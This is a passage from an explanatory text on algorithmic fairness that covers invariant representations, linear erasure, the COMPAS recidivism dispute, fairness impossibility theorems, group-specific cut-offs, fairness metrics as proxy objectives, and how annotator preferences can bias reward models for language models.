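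Class-conditional invariance is also more stable when a population changes. If 30% of Group 2 became good borrowers and nothing else about good borrowers or defaulters changed, the lender would still approve 80% of good borrowers and 20% of defaulters. A marginally invariant representation instead matches each group's overall mixture of good borrowers and defaulters, so the match fails when either mixture changes.

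### Tests on census, crime, credit and X-ray data

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets (Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, American crime statistics and Taiwanese credit records) and two chest X-ray tasks. The X-ray tasks were detecting fluid in the lungs (edema) and detecting an enlarged heart, with sex as the protected attribute. To study larger differences in base rates, the researchers removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer.

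They first tried adversarial training on the X-rays, using the DANN method and a version that conditions on the label. Neither removed the information about sex at any of the eight adversary strengths tested. A probe could still rank a random man's image above a random woman's about 95% of the time. For the main comparison, they therefore used fair normalizing flows, which learn reversible transformations of the data that bring the groups' distributions closer together.

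The flows came closer to exact invariance, but no method achieved it. The table shows results for four of the seven tasks with the altered base rates. AUROC again measures ranking, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the probe, AUROC measures how well it ranks members of one group above members of the other. The calibration gap is the difference between the groups in how far the average score is from the actual share of positive cases.

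| Task and training | AUROC on the task | AUROC of the probe for group | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch census, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Dutch census, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
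| Adult, marginal | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Adult, class-conditional | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| COMPAS, marginal | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| COMPAS, class-conditional | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
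| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The Dutch task, predicting who has a high-level occupation, shows the conflict most clearly. After the researchers removed half of the women with such jobs from the data, the base rates were 20% for women and 62% for men. Ordinary training came close to equalized odds, with a gap of 0.05. Marginal invariance achieved parity, but it raised that gap to 0.31 and made the model much worse at predicting occupation level. It also did harm with the original base rates of about 33% and 63%, giving an AUROC of 0.71 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.27.

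Enforcing parity also distorted the scores. On Adult, the marginally invariant model overestimated women's chance of a high income by 12 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 11.

Parikh and colleagues present this as a general pattern, but their results are more mixed. Marginal invariance widened the equalized-odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets. It narrowed the gap on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks, where it lowered AUROC by only about 0.01. In the X-ray test data, base rates differed between groups by about 10 points for edema and 7.5 for an enlarged heart, compared with 42 in the Dutch data. The flows also removed less of the group information from the images.

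The results also depend on the cut-off that turns scores into decisions. The figures above use a cut-off chosen to balance the two kinds of error. With a standard cut-off of 0.5, the marginally invariant model on Adult had an equalized-odds gap of only 0.06 because it predicted a high income for very few people of either sex, which also made it of little use.

How much class-conditional invariance helped on the tabular data is somewhat uncertain. A listing of individual training runs in the same paper gives equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult, instead of 0.08, and 0.06 or 0.07 on the Dutch data, instead of 0.03. Probes in that listing could still predict sex among people with the same label, so those models were further from class-conditional invariance. Most of the paper's other tables agree with the lower figures.

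Parity also doesn't require matching whole representations. When Parikh and colleagues matched only the distribution of the final scores on the Dutch data, they reached the same parity gap with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for matching representations. But the equalized-odds gap was still 0.26. A developer who needs parity for one decision can avoid some of the loss in accuracy by matching scores, but the conflict with equalized odds remains.

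### What class-conditional invariance hides

People with the same label can differ in ways that matter. Suppose a label records only whether a patient has a disease, but 20% of ill men and 50% of ill women have a severe form of it. A representation that recorded severity would have different distributions for ill men and ill women. To make the distributions match, training must either discard severity or give some severely ill women the same representation as mildly ill men. A doctor who used the model's scores to decide whom to treat first would then delay care for some of the patients who needed it most.

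Calibration can also suffer, as it did for the original lender, whose scores meant different things in the two groups despite equal error rates. In experiments by Parikh and colleagues, class-conditional invariance increased the calibration gap on all seven tasks, though only very slightly on the Dutch data.

The researchers list several limits. Their models were only approximately invariant, the larger differences in base rates were artificial, and they tested only classification tasks. The crime dataset was also so small that results varied widely between training runs.

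### The same conflict in linear erasure

A similar conflict affects LEACE, the one-step eraser that gives every group the same average representation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this conflict in a privacy setting. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have had a chest tube inserted to treat one. Among the study's 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

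A linear score might average 10 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. Images with a tube would then average 8.8 and images without one 1.1. LEACE removes this difference because it gives every linear score the same average in both groups. A score can meet that condition only by having the same average for collapsed and healthy lungs, which makes it useless, or by depending on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. For example, it could subtract 7.7 whenever there is a tube, so that treated collapsed lungs average 2.3 and untreated ones 10.

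This argument holds for any linear score whenever the label and the attribute are correlated. So if a linear signal for the task survives, the attribute cannot be erased both across the whole population and within each label. He and colleagues prove a matching result for non-linear erasure. If a representation is fully independent of the attribute, no informative score computed from it can be independent of the attribute within each label.

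They also built an eraser that equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead. It needs both labels when the hospital fits it, but not when the hospital applies it to new images. They tested it with representations from an image model trained on chest X-rays:

| Representation | Collapsed lung, linear classifier (AUROC) | Collapsed lung, small neural network (AUROC) | Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis (AUROC) |
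|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| After LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| After within-label erasure | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

The within-label eraser recovered about three quarters of the performance the linear classifier had lost, and it hid the tube within each diagnosis about as well as LEACE did. As the example predicts, LEACE mainly harmed the detection of treated collapsed lungs. A linear classifier's AUROC for separating them from healthy images fell from 0.95 to 0.61, while its AUROC for untreated collapsed lungs fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

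The small neural network performed almost as well after either eraser, so erasure mainly hurt linear classifiers. Neither eraser stopped a neural network from detecting the tube.

This was a single pair of labels with an unusually strong correlation, and a chest tube is not a protected attribute. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, most of them weakly correlated. Across all 85 pairs, the within-label eraser's advantage was too small to pass the significance test they had set in advance. In the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, it removed about two thirds of the loss it was designed to prevent. They suggest that erasing race or sex from medical images would also suppress real differences between groups in how common a disease is, but they did not test this.

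### Similar people, different treatment

When relevant features differ between groups, an invariant representation may have to take group into account. If it keeps those features, it has to measure them relative to the average for each person's group, as the debiased model in Zhang and colleagues' toy example did. The network that computes the representation then needs each person's group as an input, or has to infer it from correlated features.

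Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that image networks do infer a protected attribute such as sex when developers train them for parity. They trained networks on celebrity photographs to predict one attribute, such as whether someone is smiling, with a penalty on the parity gap for the protected attribute. They tested 72 pairs of attributes at 12 penalty strengths each, and measured how accurately a linear probe could predict the protected attribute from the last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to predict. For networks that predicted whether annotators had called a person attractive, the probe's accuracy on sex rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

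The networks behaved as if they were applying a different cut-off to each sex. To show this, Lohaus and colleagues trained a network with two outputs, one for the task and one for sex, and added them together:

combined score = task score + a₁ × inferred sex + a₂

With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this sum matched a parity-trained network's decisions about as well as the same network retrained from a new random start did. The researchers then replaced each person's inferred sex with a typical value for the other sex and left the rest of the sum unchanged. This changed about 30% of decisions for the networks closest to parity, compared with about 7% from retraining alone. Few decisions changed when the penalty had only slightly reduced the parity gap, as with smiling.

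American law restricts treating people differently by race or sex, even to correct an imbalance. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, forbids using different cut-off scores for different groups on employment tests. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that infers sex and shifts its cut-off accordingly is probably unlawful in many settings, and they call for legal reform to allow such methods. European law is less restrictive.

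They tested parity penalties and a method that changes training labels, not adversarial debiasing. They don't expect the same result from methods that remove group information from the last layer, though they leave open whether earlier layers would still encode it. Parikh and colleagues extend the concern to invariant representations in general. They argue that if a disease looks different in two groups, matching the groups' distributions can require a network to treat similar patients differently. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not measure how often this happens.

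A developer could instead require a model's prediction to stay the same if a person's group changes and everything else stays fixed. Such a model can still select groups at different rates when their members differ. But it is hard to define what "everything else" includes. For example, changing a patient's sex in a chest X-ray would also change the anatomy, and perhaps how the disease appears.

### The case for removing some group information

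The costs above come from near-complete removal, and partial removal can do better. Parikh and colleagues varied how strongly they enforced marginal invariance on the edema task:

| Strength | Diagnostic AUROC | AUROC of the probe for sex | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | 0.978 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
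| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.631 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.101 |

Enforcing parity at medium strength cut the equalized-odds gap by about 80% with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, but stricter enforcement widened the gap again. The results for an enlarged heart followed the same pattern. The ordinary networks had evidently encoded sex more strongly than the diagnosis required, and the mild constraint acted as a regulariser, removing some of the excess.

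Parikh and colleagues suspect that this explains why earlier researchers reported good results from adversarial training, which reduced the group information without removing it. Their own adversarial networks fit this explanation, with fairly small fairness gaps even though a probe could easily identify sex. But on Adult, marginal invariance widened the equalized-odds gap at every strength, and on the Dutch data only weak settings avoided harm.

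Marginal invariance can also be the only option, because class-conditional training needs a label for every example. A developer adapting a model to a new hospital may have no diagnoses from that hospital.

A more basic objection to judging parity by the errors it causes is that those errors are measured against recorded labels. In the earlier example of biased assessors, half of the applicants in both groups were qualified, but the assessors recorded base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Selection by merit accepts half of each group. Measured against the records, it makes no errors in A and is wrong about 30% of B, which is the minimum that the bound allows under parity. Measured against true merit, it makes no errors. The theorem is correct in both cases, but the 30 points of error measured against the records come entirely from the assessors' mistakes.

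Parikh and colleagues advise developers to avoid marginal invariance unless base rates are nearly equal, and they see no reason to prefer it to class-conditional invariance. That advice depends on accurate labels. If the assessors' records were used as labels, class-conditional invariance would push a model away from selection by merit, just as equalized odds would.

Even when the labels are correct, whether to enforce parity remains an open question, because a real difference in base rates may result from past injustice. If fewer people in one group can repay a loan because employers discriminated against them, a lender that enforces parity will make some loans that end in default, and those defaults can hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. Whether wider access to credit justifies that harm is a policy question, and the bound only gives the smallest number of mistaken decisions that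 parity would involve.

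## Conflicts between fairness criteria

The information an engineer gives the adversary determines which fairness criterion the model is trained to meet. When base rates differ between groups, a model that meets one criterion usually violates others. The best-known dispute over which violation matters concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

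Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of these scores and checked them against later criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
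|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate (rated higher risk among those who did not reoffend) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate (rated low risk among those who did reoffend) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision (reoffended among those rated higher risk) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

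ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica*, pointing to the last row of the table, where the two groups are close. A judge could therefore take a higher-risk rating to mean much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the product's customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looked very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal.

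Several technical objections mattered less than this disagreement. Northpointe complained that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as higher risk, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a large gap in error rates even when only scores above 7 counted. The gap shrank but did not disappear when she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. After these adjustments, the odds of a higher-risk rating among people who did not reoffend were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants.

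*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects precision, which depends on the proportion of people who reoffend. It hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who do not reoffend and the second only from people who do.

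ProPublica also made a mistake that favoured its own argument. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* uses likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk rating multiplies the odds of reoffending. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite. Among defendants with higher scores, 59% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants reoffended, because Black defendants had a higher base rate of reoffending.

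### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings follow from each other. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR for the false positive rate, FNR for the false negative rate and PPV for precision. The tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio between these two numbers. At a precision of 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Therefore:

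N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives her identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If precision and the false negative rate are the same in two groups and the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. Here is the arithmetic for two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both:

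| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged (one for every four correct flags) | 100 | 40 |
| People who would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates comes from base rates. With the same precision and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white ones, the tool would have had a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants. The actual figure for Black defendants was 45%, mainly because the tool flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

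Chouldechova calculates that closing the gap while keeping precision equal would have required raising the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. She suggests that it may be better to let precision differ, which a court could do by using a different cut-off for each group.

### The theorem for risk scores

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes-or-no rating. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions for such scores: calibration by group, equal average scores in both groups for people with a positive label, and equal average scores in both groups for people with a negative label. The paper proves that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

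The reason takes a few lines. Suppose that people with a positive label average a score of x in both groups, and people with a negative label average y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to:

y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

When base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, so the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0).

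The other exception, equal base rates, makes it possible to meet all three conditions but doesn't guarantee that any particular model will. A score that gives everyone the base rate would meet them, but it wouldn't help a judge tell defendants apart. More informative scores may also meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores assigned by a panel of human experts.

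### The Pokémon Theorem

Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria, however long, can certify that a model is fair if the groups' data differ at all.

Each criterion in Smola and Smola's main theorem compares the average of some quantity between two groups. Suppose everyone in group A earns $50,000, while half of group B earns $30,000 and the other half $70,000. These groups pass a test of equal average income but fail a test of equal average squared income. Other pairs of groups would pass both tests and fail a third. Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between two groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as one direction in that space. The groups pass a criterion if the arrow does not extend in its direction. Any finite list of criteria leaves some directions unchecked, so two groups may pass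 every criterion on the list and still differ. This is true even when base rates are equal, a case the earlier theorems exempt.

The theorem counts every remaining difference between the groups' data as unfairness, including differences nobody would object to, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The largest possible remaining difference also shrinks as the list of fairness criteria grows. On the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure once the list included the two best criteria.

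Another result in the paper has more direct consequences for adversarial debiasing. Like He and colleagues, Smola and Smola prove that no useful representation can have both marginal and class-conditional invariance when base rates differ. They also calculate the price of partial invariance. For yes-or-no decisions, the limit is:

TPR − FPR ≤ (parity gap + equalized-odds gap) / difference in base rates

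TPR and FPR are the true positive and false positive rates, and the equalized-odds gap is the larger of the differences between groups in these two rates. The lender from the first example has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, so its equalized-odds gap is zero. Its parity gap is 18 points, and the base rates differ by 30 points. The lender is exactly at the limit because 18/30 is 60%, which equals the difference between its TPR and FPR. To halve its parity gap while keeping error rates equal across groups, it would have to reduce that difference to 30 points.

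### Which criterion matters when

The argument for equal error rates, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, is that people who will not reoffend have done nothing to warrant higher scores than similar people in another group. Chouldechova connects this to punishment by supposing that a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence. Non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate then serve longer on average than those in the other group, by that amount multiplied by the gap between the two rates. On the COMPAS figures, if each higher-risk rating added a year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts.

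Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), argues that unequal error rates need not be unfair. He imagines people who each carry a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and who are assigned to two rooms. A predictor reads the mark, reports it as the score and predicts heads if it is above one half. The predictor ignores which room a person is in and uses the best information anyone could have, so it does not seem unfair to anyone. But its error rates can differ between the rooms. If each coin has either an 80% or a 20% chance of heads, the expected false positive rate is 20% in a room with equal numbers of the two kinds, and about 3% in a room where only one coin in eight is of the 80% kind. The predictor violates equalized odds and demographic parity, but it is calibrated. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration could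 be a requirement of fairness.

The example counts against the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. It is a weaker guide to real courts, where nobody knows a defendant's true chance of reoffending and the label is arrest rather than reoffending. Calibration is also easy to satisfy in objectionable ways. A lender that ignored applicants' credit histories and scored everyone by their neighbourhood's average could be calibrated for every group and still turn away reliable borrowers in poor areas. Kleinberg and colleagues give a more practical reason to want calibration. If a score means different things in two groups, its users have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

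The case for parity is strongest when differences in base rates result from injustice, because an accurate model then predicts a situation that someone wants to change. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of a college that lowers its admission standard for one group. The group's average qualifications might rise over time, because more children would grow up with college-educated parents and because students have more reason to study when admission is within reach. They warn that models of such effects depend heavily on their assumptions. Parity reduces measured accuracy immediately, while its benefit depends on the belief that the disparities in the data should not be reproduced.

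Chouldechova finds parity hard to justify for predictions of reoffending but suited to hiring and admissions. Smola and Smola similarly suggest that hiring may call for equal selection rates and the courts for equal error rates. This seems a sensible starting point, since a false positive in court can deprive an innocent person of their freedom, while an employer distributes opportunities that past discrimination may have denied people.

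Label bias can undermine both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded as non-reoffenders may therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders more often in one group than in the other, neither ProPublica's error rates nor Northpointe's precision describes actual offending.

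### Levelling down and minimum standards

Groups can be equal even when all of them do badly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on the Adult dataset, the gap in false negative rates narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. This problem is central to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), in which Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that many fairness methods reach parity by levelling down, and that researchers rarely ask whether a smaller gap has helped anyone.

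Suppose a cancer test detects 90% of cases in group A and 70% in group B. Lowering A's rate to 70% would close the gap, but 20 more of every 100 patients with cancer in A would go undiagnosed, and no patient in B would benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead. If the minimum were 80%, A would keep its 90% and the developer would have to improve the test for B, perhaps by collecting more data on B's patients or by accepting more false alarms among them.

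A minimum level of performance for each group still leaves a gap between groups, and someone has to decide how high the minimum should be. It may also be impossible to meet if the available measurements contain little information about one group. Some decisions are also zero-sum. For example, a care programme with a fixed number of places can't admit more patients from one group without admitting fewer from another, so a loss for the better-off group is not always wasteful.

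Exact equality of error rates seems especially prone to levelling down. Smola and Smola worked out the most informative decisions possible under exactly equal error rates for ten random splits of each of three datasets. In all 30 cases, the group whose outcomes were harder to predict lost nothing compared with the best cut-off rule for that group alone. The entire loss fell on the group that was easier to predict.

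### Setting cut-offs after training

A developer can also train a model in the ordinary way and then choose a separate cut-off for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this in the 2016 paper that introduced equalized odds. Lowering a group's cut-off raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. For equal opportunity, the developer only has to find cut-offs at which the true positive rates match.

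Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because a single cut-off per group has to match both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Suppose a lender's scores are more informative for group A than for group B. At a false positive rate of 20%, the lender approves 90% of good borrowers in A but only 80% in B. To equalize the true positive rates, it can ignore the scores of one in seven applicants in A, chosen at random, and approve 20% of them by lottery. A's false positive rate stays at 20%, and its true positive rate falls to 6/7 × 90% + 1/7 × 20% = 80%.

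This lottery is easy to overlook in practice. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, noticed that a widely used tool for adjusting cut-offs gave different results in otherwise identical runs because it made some decisions at random. Narla had to fix the tool's random seed to get the same output twice. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example where tolerating a gap of five points removes the need for a lottery.

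Adjusting cut-offs takes little computation and works with any model that produces scores, including one bought from a vendor. Hardt and colleagues proved that the adjusted decisions are nearly the best possible under equalized odds if the model's scores are nearly the best possible by squared loss. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that the best trade-offs between fairness and performance all come from applying group-specific cut-offs to each person's true probability of a positive label. Any training method that found such a trade-off would therefore tend to make the same decisions.

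An optimal rule that satisfies a fairness criterion can include an upper cut-off, under which a lender accepts applicants below a certain probability of repayment and rejects more reliable ones from the same group. Such a rule can satisfy the criterion between groups while treating people within a group perversely. The same problem can arise in a network trained with a fairness constraint, where it is harder to see.

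### Comparisons with methods used during training

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on census and health-survey data, in 11 settings, to test whether more elaborate methods beat simple cut-offs. Earlier comparisons had often been misleading because researchers held the cut-off method to exact equality while allowing their own methods a small gap, and because the methods started from different underlying models.

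To remove the second problem, Cruz and Hardt chose new cut-offs for each group in every fairness-trained model, purely to maximize accuracy, a step they call "unprocessing". This shows how good the model's scores are without the fairness constraint. They then picked the model with the most accurate unprocessed decisions and adjusted its cut-offs to allow gaps of various sizes. At every level of fairness, this model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

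The fairness methods did help on three of the five census tasks, where a model trained with one of them produced the most accurate scores. A developer could then adjust those scores like any others. But the study did not include adversarial debiasing, and it covered only tabular data. On images and text, a model's scores may be further from the best possible, which would weaken the theoretical case for cut-offs.

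Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, tested adversarial debiasing and a method that changes a model's decisions afterwards to equalise error rates. The table shows results for three of their six tasks. Each figure is an average over three random splits of the data, and the results for each method are also averaged over four types of model.

| Task and method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gap in true positive rates | Average of true and false positive gaps |
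|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex: no debiasing | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points | 8.6 points |
| Adult, sex: adversary | 84.1% | 4.8 points | 21.8 points | 11.7 points |
| Adult, sex: adjusted afterwards | 82.6% | 10.5 points | 3.7 points | 2.6 points |
| COMPAS, sex: no debiasing | 64.6% | 28.4 points | 22.1 points | 25.9 points |
| COMPAS, sex: adversary | 65.0% | 34.8 points | 26.9 points | 32.9 points |
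| COMPAS, sex: adjusted afterwards | 60.9% | 4.0 points | 2.5 points | 2.8 points |
| COMPAS, race: no debiasing | 64.6% | 28.7 points | 23.6 points | 25.7 points |
| COMPAS, race: adversary | 65.3% | 13.7 points | 11.3 points | 13.4 points |
| COMPAS, race: adjusted afterwards | 60.5% | 2.4 points | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |

On the Adult dataset, the adversary cut the parity gap by nearly three quarters but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in their early attempts, which often ended up closer to parity than to equalized odds. On COMPAS, the adversary halved the gaps for race but widened all three gaps for sex.

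On all six tasks, adjusting decisions after training left a smaller average gap in error rates than the adversary did, but gave lower accuracy, by 0.7 to 4.8 points. These results do not establish which method is better because the two reached different levels of fairness, which is the first of the two problems that Cruz and Hardt described. A proper comparison would relax the adjustment until its gap matched the adversary's and then compare accuracy.

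Smola and Smola's experiments come closer to such a test. They trained adversarial encoders and two other kinds of fair representation on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data, with many settings of the fairness weight. Most of the classifiers fell well short of the theoretical limit on TPR − FPR. Randomised cut-offs set separately for each group reached the limit, up to the most informative decisions possible with exactly equal error rates. The comparison favours cut-offs for a single known decision. Designing a fair representation is harder because other people may use it for decisions that its designers did not foresee.

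Adjusting cut-offs can also fail. Narla tested the method on data from lending, education, health care and other fields. It narrowed the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5. It also narrowed the gap in the other five large-gap cases once Narla either left out very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data the model had not trained on. A developer who adjusts cut-offs therefore needs enough examples from each group outside the training data.

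### Legal limits on cut-offs by group

The method requires a decision-maker to know each person's group and apply a different standard based on it, which American law forbids in employment tests. But an employer whose selection rates differ too much between groups can face a claim of indirect discrimination. Under a guideline of the US employment regulator, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

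Moving a single cut-off for everyone avoids the legal problem but may achieve little. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems controlled by vendors, one such method lowered the shared cut-off from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46, but the decisions changed only modestly.

Adversarial debiasing can produce a model that never receives a person's race or sex, which appears legally safer. But if the best trade-offs all use different cut-offs for different groups, such a model can reach them only by inferring a person's group from correlated features. The networks that Lohaus and colleagues trained for parity did this.

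### Fairness metrics as proxy objectives

Once a developer trains or selects models by a fairness metric, that metric becomes part of the proxy objective. The method in *Fairness Theatre* makes this explicit by choosing the cut-off that maximises:

λ × fairness + (1 − λ) × accuracy

"Fairness" here is a number that the developer has chosen to compute, and a model can improve it in ways that nobody wanted. Levelling down is one. Another is to satisfy a criterion for broad groups at the expense of smaller ones. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four groups and approves these numbers:

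| | Men | Women | Approval rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate by sex | 50% | 50% | |

A lender can achieve perfect parity by race and by sex while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. Chouldechova and Roth explain that group criteria protect only the average member of a group and guarantee nothing for individuals or subgroups. Researchers have responded by requiring parity across many overlapping subgroups. This prevents more of these cases, but the developer must still decide which subgroups to include.

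A metric can also miss what happens outside the model. Chouldechova and Roth note that components that each satisfy a fairness criterion can still form an unfair system, as when individually fair bidders compete in an advertising auction. Narla describes a lender whose model passes an audit at launch, then drifts when the lender retrains it or the applicants change. Overall accuracy stays steady, and nobody checks the gap between groups again.

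Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some evidence out of training and model selection, just as researchers test adversarial debiasing with a newly trained probe. Narla cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling the data to equalise base rates appeared to achieve parity on the usual metrics. When the researchers measured the result with data from an audit study, a disparity of about 10% remained.

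## Biased data in large language models and reward models

Developers train a large language model in stages, and biased data can enter at each stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a large collection of text, so it picks up the prejudices in that text along with the grammar and facts. People then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and record which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these preference labels to score replies, and developers train the language model to produce replies that score highly.

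A reward model is a trained model used as a proxy objective, so it can reproduce label bias in the annotators' choices and learn its own shortcuts.

### How a small preference grows

A reward model usually trains on the loss −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the reply the annotator chose, r₂ is the score of the other reply, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good replies, one in standard English and one in a dialect, and choose the standard English reply 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the reward model scores the standard English reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

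Training a language model on these scores can magnify the preference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that such training approximates:

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how much weight training gives to reward relative to keeping the model close to its original behaviour. If the two replies were equally likely before this training, the trained model gives the standard one 60% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 5.

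Better preference labels may not fully correct a reward model, because it starts out as a pretrained language model and keeps some of that model's tendencies. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The pretrained models already differed in the same way. These differences concern values rather than the treatment of protected groups, but prejudices in pretraining text could carry over to a reward model in the same way.

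Preference labels can also teach shortcuts, such as favouring longer replies. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes training on ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ only in irrelevant details. In its hotel-recommendation task, these details include the street number and the size of the lobby.

### Reward models and African American English

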